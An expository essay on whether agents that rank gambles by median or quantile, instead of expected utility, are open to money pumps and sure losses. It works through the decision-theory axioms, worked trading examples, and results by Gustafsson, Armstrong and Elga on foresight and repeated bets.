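# Exploitability of AI agents that do not maximise expected utility

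## Expected utility and what counts as exploitation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The prevailing answer is that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely each one is. One well-known argument for this answer is that an agent following a different rule, such as picking the option with the best median outcome, will accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer and gives it nothing in return. This is a serious objection to other rules, but its force depends partly on what counts as exploitation.

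### Gambles and their averages

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes more. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is then

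EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If the agent values every dollar equally, utility is just the number of dollars, and the example lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. The agent would take it over a sure $150. Most people care less about an extra dollar the more dollars they have. If utility is instead the square root of the money, the lottery's expected utility is about 13.02, the same as that of a sure $170 or so. The agent would then swap the lottery for a sure $171, even though the lottery pays $180 on average. Economists usually model caution about risk this way, by changing the shape of the utility function while still averaging utility over the outcomes.

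Why average at all? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the averaging from four conditions on preferences, known as axioms. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare everything with everything.
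- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which B ~ pA + (1 − p)C. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides, in the same proportion, never changes the preference.

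An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for the choice of zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. So an agent that does not maximise the expectation of any utility function must violate at least one axiom. A critic who wants to show that such agents are exploitable can therefore look, for each axiom, for a set of trades that exploits agents who violate it. Gustafsson (2022) does this in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

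### Medians and quantiles

The median of a gamble is the first outcome, counting from worst to best, at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. In the example lottery, the $100 prize has a probability of 0.5, so the median is $100, and a median chooser prefers the sure $150.

The median is one of a family. For any level t between 0 and 1, the quantile at t is the lowest outcome x such that the chance of getting x or less is at least t:

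Q_t(L) = min { x : P(outcome ≤ x) ≥ t }.

The example lottery has a quantile of $200 at t = 0.7 and $300 at t = 0.8. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) introduced the model of an agent that picks one level and always chooses the gamble with the best outcome at that level. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) later gave the model its own axioms. Agents that pick a low level are cautious. An agent with t = 0 looks only at the worst possible outcome, and an agent with t = 1 looks only at the best.

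Quantiles depend on outcomes only through their ranking. Manski proved that a quantile maximiser therefore makes the same choices under any utility function that keeps this ranking. Taking the square root made the expected-utility maximiser more cautious, but a median chooser values the lottery at $100 with or without it. Rostek points out that this suits outcomes such as careers or school grades, which people can rank without being able to say how far apart they are.

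Medians entered arguments about exploitation because of more unusual gambles. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a short phrase can name a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, used more manageable figures. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, and Pascal puts the chance of delivery at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He would therefore give up one happy day for an expected 100. Pascal maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility, so he hands over the wallet.

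Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated in this way and had no instinct to dismiss the offer. A median chooser doesn't need that instinct. Paying the mugger almost certainly leads to a lost wallet, so that is the median outcome, and the agent refuses. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, counts this among the main attractions of the rule. One reader replied to Armstrong that an agent whose utility has an upper limit can also refuse the mugger, while still satisfying all four axioms.

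Some gambles have no usable average. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if that happens on flip n. Every possible n adds one dollar to the average, so the average is infinite. The Petrograd game pays a dollar more in every case, which is obviously better, but its average is also infinite. In the Pasadena game, the player receives 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. The terms of the average are then 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and adding them in different orders can give any total. The Altadena game adds a dollar to every outcome of the Pasadena game.

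Comparing medians ranks the better game higher in both pairs. The Petrograd game has a median of $3 and the St Petersburg game $2, and the Altadena game has a median of $3 and the Pasadena game $2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule of Mark Colyvan's that also gets both comparisons right. It takes the difference between the two games' payoffs in each case and averages those differences, and it agrees with expected utility on ordinary gambles.

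Ranking gambles by their median ignores how good or bad the outcomes are in the rest of the distribution. Another objection raised in the discussion of Armstrong's essay involves a button that kills the agent with probability 49% and otherwise pays $5. A median chooser presses it if this is the only decision it will ever make. Armstrong replied that this problem fades once the agent ranks plans for a lifetime of choices instead of single choices. Manski had noticed a milder form of the problem. A 51% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing has the same median, $10, as a 51% chance of $10 and otherwise a loss of $1,000. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two gambles, though nobody could have a reason to prefer the second. Manski proposed breaking such ties with further criteria.

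### Two axioms kept, two broken

A median chooser ranks gambles by their medians. Each gamble has one median, and the agent already has a ranking of outcomes, so its preferences over gambles are complete and transitive.

Ranking gambles by their median violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the options are $100, $50 and $0. A mixture of $100 and $0 has a median of $100 if the chance of $100 is above one half, and a median of $0 otherwise. No mixture has a median of $50, so none is exactly as good as a sure $50.

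Gustafsson uses a weaker form of continuity, which requires only that some mixture of the best and worst options be better than the middle option and some other mixture be worse. A median chooser satisfies this condition in the example just given, because it prefers a 90% chance of $100 to $50, and $50 to a 10% chance of $100. It violates the condition only where a gamble splits at exactly one half, such as a coin flip between $0 and $100, which has a median of $0. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a sure $100 in place of the flip, the chance of ending with nothing drops to just under one half and the median rises to $100. An agent holding the coin flip would pay $99 for that improvement, because its median after paying would be $1 instead of $0.

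Gustafsson shows that every agent that violates this weaker axiom but satisfies the other three will pay some fixed sum for a change, however small the probability that the change will occur. He calls this only almost a money pump because the counterparty (whoever is offering the trades) runs a tiny risk of having to deliver something.

The agent violates independence more clearly. Suppose A is a sure $50 and B is a 60% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. B has a median of $100, so the agent prefers B. Mixing each option with a 20% chance of getting nothing turns A into an 80% chance of $50, with a median of $50, and B into a 48% chance of $100, with a median of $0. The agent now prefers the mixture containing A, although both options were mixed with the same risk. If it survives that risk, it will prefer B again, so a counterparty who can trade with it both before and after the risk resolves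 may be able to exploit the reversal.

### The money pump

The oldest money-pump argument concerns transitivity. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker choosing between cups A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, so in each pair prefers the cup with less sugar for the sake of health. The difference between A and C is noticeable, and there the drinker prefers C, the sweeter cup. The drinker therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity.

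Suppose the drinker has cup A. A counterparty offers C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The drinker accepts each offer and ends up with cup A again, three pence poorer, and the counterparty can repeat the cycle.

Schwarz's lecture chapter *Risk* explains the flaw in this version, which is that it works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. Gustafsson requires that the agent in a money pump know all the offers in advance. Otherwise the agent may lose only because the counterparty has better information, which would not show a defect in the agent's preferences. A drinker who knows the offers can avoid the trap through foresight (predicting one's own later choices and allowing for them now). The drinker can predict that holding B would lead to paying for A at the last step. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending with A,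 and the drinker prefers C to A, so the drinker stops at C, having paid one penny for a cup they preferred to the original.

The repair is to ask for the money first. The drinker holds A and knows that three offers may come, in this order:

1. Pay a penny, keep A, and hear no more offers.
2. If the drinker refused to pay, swap A for B, and the offers end.
3. If the drinker refused that too, swap A for C.

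The drinker reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, the drinker would take C, which is better than A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and B is better. That makes the first offer a choice between A less a penny and B. A is better than B by more than a penny, so the drinker pays. Refusing all three offers would have left the drinker with the same cup of coffee and the penny, so foresight leads to the loss here. An agent that resolved at the outset to refuse every offer, and did so, would avoid the loss, but Gustafsson rejects that defence.

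Gustafsson uses the pump to test the preferences themselves, so such counterparties only have to be possible, not common. This particular pump does not work against a median chooser, whose preferences are never cyclic. Any argument against choosing by the median has to rely on the axioms that this rule violates.

### Sure losses, bad bargains and expected losses

The coffee drinker suffers a sure loss, which means ending up worse off than if no trade had taken place, whatever happens. In betting, a set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Suppose an agent prices a $1 bet on one horse at 30 cents and a $1 bet on a second horse at 30 cents, but prices a $1 bet that either horse wins at only 50 cents. A bookmaker sells the agent the two separate bets for 60 cents and buys the combined bet for 50. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the agent loses 10 cents. Each bet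 was fair by the agent's own odds, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses, a set of such bets can still guarantee a loss.

In everyday speech, though, exploitation often means leaving someone with a poor share of the gains from trade. If a painter would sell a picture for as little as $1,000 and a collector would pay up to $5,000, a collector who knows this can offer $1,001. Both gain, but the collector takes $3,999 of the $4,000 that the sale creates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, most philosophers think such a deal is exploitative because it is unfair. An agent that maximises expected utility perfectly can still get a deal this bad. Changing how the painter ranks gambles would not help, because the disadvantage comes from what the collector knows.

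The dispute over median choosers is mostly about expected losses, where the agent ends up worse off on average though not in every outcome. Suppose a median chooser owns a ticket with a 49% chance of $1,000. The ticket's median payoff is $0, so the agent sells it for $1, giving up $489 on average. It is unclear whether this is exploitation, because the agent is better off by its own standard: its median payoff has risen from $0 to $1. Calling the sale a loss assumes that the mean is the right measure of a gamble, which the median chooser denies. Manski takes a permissive view of this kind, on which any pattern of choice that fits some consistent ordering of gambles may count as rational.

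The usual reply, which works only up to a point, appeals to the long run. Schwarz's example is a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Its expected profit is 10p, and over many rounds the average profit per round will almost certainly be close to 10p. Similarly, someone who sells ticket after ticket for a dollar is almost certain to end up far behind, so the median outcome of the whole series is also very bad.

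Schwarz also describes a startup that repays an investment tenfold with a probability of 20% and otherwise loses it. The expected payback is twice the stake. An investor who puts everything into such a venture ten times in a row goes bankrupt with a probability above 0.9999998. An expected-utility maximiser who is strongly averse to ruin would also decline, so the example is a stronger objection to averaging money than to averaging utility. Still, a sensible agent clearly does not have to pursue a higher average.

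Expected-utility maximisers can also be accused of being exploitable. In Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", the expected-utility maximiser hands over his wallet, and a median maximiser would say that the mugger had robbed him. As Armstrong puts it, the median maximiser expects to win, while the mean maximiser wins in expectation. Neither can show that the other has lost without using a standard that the other rejects.

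A sure loss is different, because an agent that is worse off in every outcome has a lower mean, a lower median and a lower quantile at every level. But a trade that is almost certain to lose money can still be a good deal by the median. The agent that paid $99 to improve its coin flip comes out ahead only if the one-in-a-million replacement happens and the flip would have paid nothing. In that one case in two million, it is $1 better off than if it had refused to trade. In every other case it is $99 worse off.

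## How a counterparty pumps money from a median chooser

A counterparty can exploit a median chooser's violation of independence by charging it to swap one gamble for another before a shared risk resolves and then charging it again to swap back.

Suppose a draw will pay the agent $10 with probability 0.4. The agent also holds one of two tickets, which pays out only if the draw fails. In that case, ticket A pays $1 for sure, while ticket B pays $10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing.

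Before the draw, an agent holding B has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 chance of getting $10, so its median payoff is $10. An agent holding A has a 40% chance of $10 and a 60% chance of $1, so its median payoff is $1. The agent therefore prefers B. If the draw fails, A still pays $1, but B has a 60% chance of paying nothing. B's median payoff is then $0, so the agent prefers A.

An expected-utility maximiser never switches like this. Before the draw, exchanging A for B changes its expected utility by 0.6 × [EU(B) − EU(A)]. After a failed draw, the same exchange changes it by EU(B) − EU(A), which has the same sign. An agent that values every dollar equally prefers B both times, because B is worth $4 on average, while one that is risk-averse enough prefers A both times.

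### Swapping and swapping back

The agent starts with A, and the counterparty offers to exchange it for B at a price of 10 cents. If the agent treats this as its last trade, accepting raises its median from $1 to $9.90, so it accepts. If the draw then fails, the counterparty offers to return A for another 10 cents. Keeping B would leave the agent with a median of minus 10 cents, while swapping back would leave it with a sure 80 cents, so it accepts again.

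| | Draw succeeds (40%) | Draw fails, B would pay (24%) | Draw fails, B would not pay (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A throughout | $10.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Keep B throughout | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| Swap A for B and back | $9.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The agent loses 10 cents if the draw succeeds and 20 cents if it fails, so this is a sure loss. The counterparty takes no risk, because either both tickets become void or the counterparty gets B back.

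Ten cents is also far less than the agent would pay. It would accept any price under $9 for the first swap and any price under $1 for the second. At prices of $8.99 and 99 cents, it loses $8.99 if the draw succeeds and $9.98 if it fails.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, used the same trick against a common pattern of choice. Most people prefer a sure $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. In Yudkowsky's game, someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends with no prize if the die shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize. Setting A gives the sure $24,000, and setting B gives the 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player pays a penny to move it to B. If the die shows 34 or less, the player pays another penny to move it back.

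A counterparty could not exploit a median chooser with these gambles. The chooser is indifferent between a 33% and a 34% chance of winning, since both have a median of $0, and after a good roll it prefers the gamble on $27,000 to the sure $24,000. The counterparty needs a gamble whose chance of winning crosses one half when the shared risk goes away, such as B, whose chance falls from 64% to 40%.

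Paying the two pennies never makes the player better off than leaving the switch alone. One reader told Yudkowsky that they would happily pay both, just as they don't regret paying for insurance in a year when they stay healthy. The comparison doesn't quite work, because insurance does leave the buyer better off when something goes wrong.

### Strong and weak pumps

*Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) identifies which violations of the axioms lead to strong money pumps and which lead to weak ones. In both kinds, the agent likes each trade at least as much as refusing it and strictly prefers at least one trade, so the counterparty can charge for that trade. A strong pump returns both parties to their starting assets, with no gamble having paid out in the meantime. A weak pump returns the agent to the position it would have been in without trading, but some gambles may have paid out along the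 way.

Armstrong proved that an agent with complete preferences is immune to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive. In a strong pump, the agent trades through a series of gambles and ends up back at the first, with each gamble at least as good as the one before and at least one strictly better. If the agent's preferences were transitive, the first gamble would have to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible. If they are not transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C but C ≻ A, a counterparty can lead the agent from A to C to B and back to A.

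The result for weak pumps concerns independence. The proof uses an equivalent condition, which compares two packages of gambles. Package X yields X₁ with probability p and X₂ otherwise, and package Y yields Y₁ with probability p and Y₂ otherwise. The condition is:

If pX₁ + (1 − p)X₂ ≻ pY₁ + (1 − p)Y₂, then X₁ ≻ Y₁ or X₂ ≻ Y₂.

So if one package is better before a draw, it must also be better after at least one result of the draw. This condition implies independence. If X is better than Y, and X₂ and Y₂ are the same gamble, then X₁ must be better than Y₁, because nothing is strictly better than itself. Conversely, independence and transitivity imply the condition. If neither part of X is better than the matching part of Y, then by independence, replacing the parts of X one at a time with those of Y never makes the package worse, so by transitivity X cannot be better than Y.

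Suppose an agent satisfies the condition and trades Y for a package X that it strictly prefers. After at least one result of the draw, it will hold something strictly better than it would have had without trading. To complete the pump, the counterparty would then have to get the agent to trade down, and the agent would refuse. The same holds for any further draws, so no counterparty can be certain of completing a weak pump.

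Now suppose that an agent violates the condition by strictly preferring X to Y, although X₁ is no better than Y₁ and X₂ is no better than Y₂. The agent starts with Y. The counterparty offers a binding contract under which the agent will get X₁ instead of Y₁, or X₂ instead of Y₂, depending on the draw. The agent pays a small fee for this because it prefers X. After the draw, the counterparty offers to trade back, and the agent accepts because what it gets is at least as good as what it gives up. The agent ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus the fee.

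In the $10 example, p is the 0.6 chance that the draw fails, X₁ is ticket B, Y₁ is ticket A, and X₂ and Y₂ are both $10. Armstrong's original statement assumed continuity, which a median chooser violates. An addendum points out that an agent that violates the condition is open to a weak pump with or without continuity.

A median chooser is therefore immune to strong pumps but vulnerable to weak ones. This limits the damage, because a counterparty can repeat a strong pump immediately until the agent runs out of money or changes its preferences, but a weak pump works only once for each draw. To repeat a weak pump, the counterparty has to find or arrange a new draw, and the agent has to keep judging each draw separately.

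### What foresight prevents

Armstrong added that an agent that violates independence can see a weak pump coming and adjust its choices to avoid it. In the $10 example, an agent with foresight knows that if it swaps A for B and the draw fails, it will pay to swap back. The first swap would therefore leave it with $9.90 if the draw succeeds and 80 cents if it fails. The median of that is 80 cents, while the median of keeping A is $1, so the agent refuses the swap and loses nothing. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised the same objection to the switch example, asking why you would pay to move the switch to B if you know that you will pay to move it back.

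An agent that knows which offers are coming can still be pumped. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, distinguish two ways of lacking foresight. A myopic agent treats each trade as the last. A naive agent considers the whole sequence of offers and starts on the plan that now seems best, without asking whether it will stick to it. In the $10 example, the naive agent's best plan is to swap A for B and then refuse to swap back, which has a median of $9.90. It makes the first swap intending to keep B. When the draw fails, it reconsiders and pays to swap back to A, so it loses as much as the myopic agent.

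Foresight protects the agent that starts with A, but that agent would still like to hold B through the draw and can't trust itself to do so. A counterparty can exploit this by selling it B with a guarantee that it can't swap back. The agent would pay any price below $9. Compared with keeping A, buying at $8.99 leaves it one cent better off if the draw fails and B then pays, a 24% chance, and $8.99 or $9.99 worse off otherwise. On average it loses $7.19. This is still only an expected loss, so a median chooser can defend the purchase by pointing out that its median rose from $1 to $1.01.

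### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

If the agent starts with B, foresight can lead to a sure loss. The counterparty announces two offers in advance:

1. Before the draw, the agent can pay $3 to keep B and hear no more offers.
2. If it does not pay and the draw fails, it can exchange B for A at no charge.

The agent knows that it would accept A after a failed draw, so refusing to pay amounts to holding A, which has a median of $1. Paying gives it a 64% chance of $7 and a 36% chance of losing $3. The median is then $7, so it pays. It would pay any price under $9, because its median after paying would still be above $1.

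The agent could have kept B for free by refusing both offers. It would then have had $10 where it now has $7, and $0 where it now owes $3, so it is $3 worse off in every outcome. It paid the $3 only to stop itself from making a later choice.

The counterparty has no reason to bluff about the second offer. After a failed draw, B is worth $4 on average and A is worth $1, so a counterparty who cares about average profit would gladly make the exchange. But the counterparty must control the agent's later opportunities. If anyone else might offer $1 for B after a failed draw, the agent can predict that it will sell B to them instead, so it gains nothing by paying the $3. The agent would then want to lock B away where it could not trade it, and would pay up to almost $9 for the lock.

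This is a case of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump, which works on any agent that prefers A to B but prefers the mixture pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C. In the $10 example, p is 0.6 and C is the $10 prize. The agent starts with the mixture containing B. It can pay a small amount to keep that mixture, or it can wait and, if the event with probability p occurs, exchange B for A. It foresees that if it waits, it will make the exchange and so end up with the mixture containing A. It likes that mixture less than the mixture containing B minus the payment, so it pays.

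The argument requires six assumptions:

- If an agent prefers one gamble to another, some small payment will leave that preference in place. The median chooser easily satisfies this assumption, since before the draw it prefers B by almost $9.
- The agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account, at least for choices that it can reach without having done anything irrational.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on what can still happen. After a failed draw, the agent must compare A and B as they are now, and ignore both the $10 it might have won and any plan it made before the draw.
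- The series of offers is possible.
- A rational agent that knows which offers are coming does not follow a plan that gives it exactly what it would get by refusing every offer, minus a payment.
- If certain preferences force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The first three assumptions explain why the agent pays when it meets such a counterparty. The last two are needed only to conclude that its preferences are irrational. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent will lose money can ignore the last two, but then has to ask how likely the agent is to meet anyone who makes these offers. An agent that commits to a whole policy in advance rejects the assumption that only what can still happen matters, because it would stick to its plan and keep B after a failed draw.

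*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay about the use of these arguments in AI safety, makes the related point that the conclusions of money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, and are not theorems. Armstrong did prove a theorem, but only for agents that accept every trade that looks good at the time. Extending the conclusion to agents with foresight takes further assumptions about how they reason.

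### Is the prediction sound?

Reasoning backwards from later choices has a known weakness. It requires an agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could only reach by acting irrationally, and it is unclear why an agent that has just made a foolish choice should assume that its next one will be sensible. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe this standard objection in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

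The Independence Money Pump avoids this problem because the agent has no further choices once it has paid. Suppose refusing to pay were rational. The agent could then reach the later offer without having acted irrationally, so it could expect to choose rationally there, which means taking A. But refusing would then amount to choosing A over B minus $3, even though the agent prefers B minus $3. So refusing is not rational. The argument never depends on what the agent would do after a mistake.

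Elga and Gustafsson show that the same kind of pump works against a much wider class of agents. Their paper is mainly about ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities, but one step of the argument applies to any agent with what they call an anticipated preference reversal. Such an agent prefers X to Y now, but knows that once it learns the answer to some question, it will like Y at least as much as X, whatever the answer is. The median chooser is one such agent. It prefers B before the draw, but it will prefer A if the draw fails and be indifferent if the draw succeeds, since both tickets will then be void.

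Their pump makes an offer after either result, so it needs a way to break the tie when the draw succeeds. In the $10 example, this means the agent starts with B and a 10-cent debt, and after the draw it can exchange both for A. It will accept after a failed draw because it prefers A, and after a successful draw because the exchange cancels the debt. Because the agent foresees this, it will pay another $3 before the draw to keep B and the debt.

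This result goes against an earlier claim by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. They showed that naive ambiguity-averse agents can choose a plan that is worse in every outcome, but said that foresight lets them avoid this. Elga and Gustafsson concede that such an argument also needs a result showing that agents with better-behaved preferences can't be pumped in the same way. Half of Armstrong's proof shows this for agents that satisfy independence and take each trade as it comes. An expected-utility maximiser with foresight also has no reason to pay in the $10 example, because if it prefers B, it will still prefer B after a failed draw and can refuse to swap.

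### Exploitation or a service?

A defender of the median could say that the counterparty sells the agent a useful service for its $3. The agent's median rises from $1 to $7, which is an improvement by its own standard. On this view, the agent could not have kept B for free, because before the draw it has no way to make itself refuse A later.

Gustafsson considers this reply for agents with cyclic preferences and accepts that paying is rational given those preferences. But the argument is an objection to the preferences themselves, which are the reason the agent cannot rely on itself to keep what it has. This seems right for the median chooser too. Nobody forces it to give up B after a failed draw, and an agent that ranked the tickets the same way before and after the draw would not need the service.

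The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a different defence, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and although neither is irrational, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden's suggestion is that an agent before the draw and the same agent after it may be like two such players. Gustafsson replies that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas the stages of a single agent have the same preferences and know what the earlier stages did, so they ought to be able to coordinate. A median chooser has the same ranking of gambles throughout. It changes its mind about the tickets because the failed draw has removed the 40% chance of $10 that had lifted B above one half.

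Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, doubts that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. He once shared the common view that foresight protects agents with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found a pump that works even on those with foresight, provided that the exploiter keeps making offers after the agent refuses. He argues, however, that rationality applies to each action separately, and that a series of rational actions can have a bad result. Every choice the median chooser makes would count as rational on this view. Paying $3 raises its median, and if it had not paid, taking A after a failed draw would have raised its median too.

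Even if his argument shows that the agent isn't irrational, the agent still loses the $3, which is a problem for someone deciding whether to let such an agent manage money. Armstrong's *Median utility rather than mean?* proposes one remedy, which is to have the agent choose once among complete policies, so that it never reconsiders after the draw.

### Buying the last sliver of a chance

A median chooser will also pay a lot for a tiny change in probability that crosses one half, as when it paid $99 to improve its coin flip. A counterparty can turn such a purchase into a sure loss. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 numbered tickets, one of which wins $10, and the agent owns numbers 1 to 4,999. Its chance of winning is 49.99%, so its median payoff is $0. The counterparty offers numbers 5,000 and 5,001 for $9. They would raise the agent's chance to 50.01% and its median payoff, after the $9 is subtracted,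 to $1, so it buys them.

On average, the two tickets are worth a fifth of a cent. The agent would have paid nothing to raise its chance from 30% to 40%, or from 60% to 70%, because neither change crosses 50%.

The agent comes out $1 ahead if one of the two new tickets wins, so a loss is not yet certain. To make it certain, the counterparty needs the lottery to have another stage, in which the organiser announces whether the winning number is among the first 4,000 before revealing the number itself. If it is, the agent has already won with its original tickets and has wasted the $9.

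If it isn't, 6,000 tickets can still win. The agent owns 1,001 of them, or 999 without the two it bought. Its chance of winning is about one in six either way, so by the median the two extra tickets are now worthless. The counterparty offers a penny for the pair. Selling them raises the agent's median by a penny, so it sells. It now has only its original tickets and is $8.99 poorer, whichever number wins.

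An agent with foresight would not have bought the two tickets, because it would have known that it would later sell them for a penny. But suppose it had owned all 5,001 tickets from the start. It can predict that if the winning number is not among the first 4,000, it will accept a penny for the last two. Selling them would lower its overall chance of winning to 49.99% and its median to one cent. It will therefore pay the counterparty $9 today not to make that offer tomorrow.

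## Repeated bets: judging each one alone or all together

A median chooser can avoid the pumps built around a single draw by judging all its decisions together, as Armstrong proposes in *Median utility rather than mean?*. He also claims that such an agent, if it faces enough decisions, will act much like one that maximises the mean. If he is right, a counterparty can't make a large profit by offering it thousands of bad bets either.

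### Why the median moves towards the mean

The median of a gamble is never more than one standard deviation from its mean. (The standard deviation measures spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.) Write μ for the mean, m for the median and σ for the standard deviation of an outcome X. Then

|μ − m| = |E(X − m)| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ.

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, but their absolute values can't. The second holds because the median is the point with the smallest average distance from the outcomes, and the third because squaring gives extra weight to large distances.

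For one bet, this bound may be very loose. Take a bet that pays $1 and carries a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Its mean is −$9 and its standard deviation is about $99.50, so the bound only places the median, which is $1, between −$108.50 and $90.50.

Over many independent bets, the median total gets closer to the mean relative to the size of the total, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If each of n bets has a mean of β and a standard deviation of at most K, the total has a mean of nβ but a standard deviation of at most K√n. The median is always within one standard deviation of the mean, so the gap between them is at most K/(β√n) as a share of the mean total. With a hundred times as many bets, this limit is ten times smaller. The limit in dollars still grows, so the median and mean are only guaranteed to get closer in relative terms.

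Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009) had already proved a similar result for a wider class of agents. It replaces independence with two conditions. The agent must value a gamble with a narrow enough spread almost as highly as getting its mean for sure, and it must never value a gamble above its mean. If such an agent is offered enough independent bets, each with a mean above some fixed positive amount and a standard deviation below some fixed limit, it will accept bets that make up nearly all of the expected gain on offer.

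A median chooser meets the first condition but not the second, since the $1 bet has a median above its mean. The conclusion still holds for it, because a median is at most one standard deviation above or below the mean. If all the bets have the same mean β, accepting all n gives a median of at least nβ − K√n. Turning down a share ε of them gives a median of at most (1 − ε)nβ + K√n. Accepting them all therefore gives a higher median once n is larger than (2K/εβ)².

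The spread that matters here is in utility, not money. Most people value a 99.999% chance of £1 almost as much as a sure £1, but someone who assigns a utility of minus ten billion to getting nothing does not.

### The same deal, n times over

Armstrong describes a deal in which the agent pays £q and receives £1 with probability p. If the deal is offered only once, then at any price between £0 and £1 the agent accepts when p is above one half and refuses otherwise. It would pay £0.99 for a 51% chance of £1 but would not pay £0.01 for a 49% chance.

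Now suppose there are n independent deals, and the agent decides in advance how many to accept. If it accepts k of them, the mean number of wins is kp. The median number of wins is kp rounded up or down to a whole number, so the median payoff is less than £1 from the mean payoff, k(p − q).

If the deals are bad (p is below q), the agent accepts k of them only if the median payoff isn't negative. The mean is less than £1 below the median, so the agent's expected loss is less than £1, however many deals the counterparty offers.

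If the deals are good, accepting all n gives a median above n(p − q) − 1, and accepting only k gives a median below k(p − q) + 1. The agent therefore stops at k only if the average gain it gives up, (n − k)(p − q), is less than £2. Armstrong gives a tighter limit of £1.

For example, suppose an agent that maximises its median gain is offered 100 deals, each costing 60p and paying £1 with probability 0.55. Each deal loses 5p on average but has a median gain of 40p. If the agent judges the deals one at a time, it accepts them all and loses £5 on average. If it judges them together, it accepts only one, because accepting two gives a median loss of 20p and accepting more never gives a median gain as high as 40p.

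If each deal instead costs 40p and pays with probability 0.45, the agent that judges them singly refuses them all and gives up £5 on average. The agent that judges them together accepts 99, because the hundredth would cost another 40p without raising the median number of wins above 45.

### Sixty-eight bad bets

In these deals the agent never loses as much as £1 at a time. The $1 bet has a much larger possible loss, and the result is less reassuring. Suppose a counterparty offers 1,000 such independent bets, each of which pays the agent $1 for certain and has a 1% chance of costing it $1,000.

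Judged singly, every bet has a median of $1. The agent accepts all 1,000 and expects to lose $9 on each, or $9,000 altogether. An agent that judges them together looks at the median of the total:

| Bets accepted | Chance of no loss | Median total | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $1 | −$9 |
| 68 | 50.5% | $68 | −$612 |
| 69 | 49.98% | −$931 | −$621 |
| 100 | 36.6% | −$900 | −$900 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |

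It accepts 68 because 0.99^68 is just above one half and 0.99^69 is just below. It has a 50.5% chance of making $68 and otherwise loses at least $932. Its expected loss of $612 is much smaller than $9,000, but still large compared with its median gain of $68.

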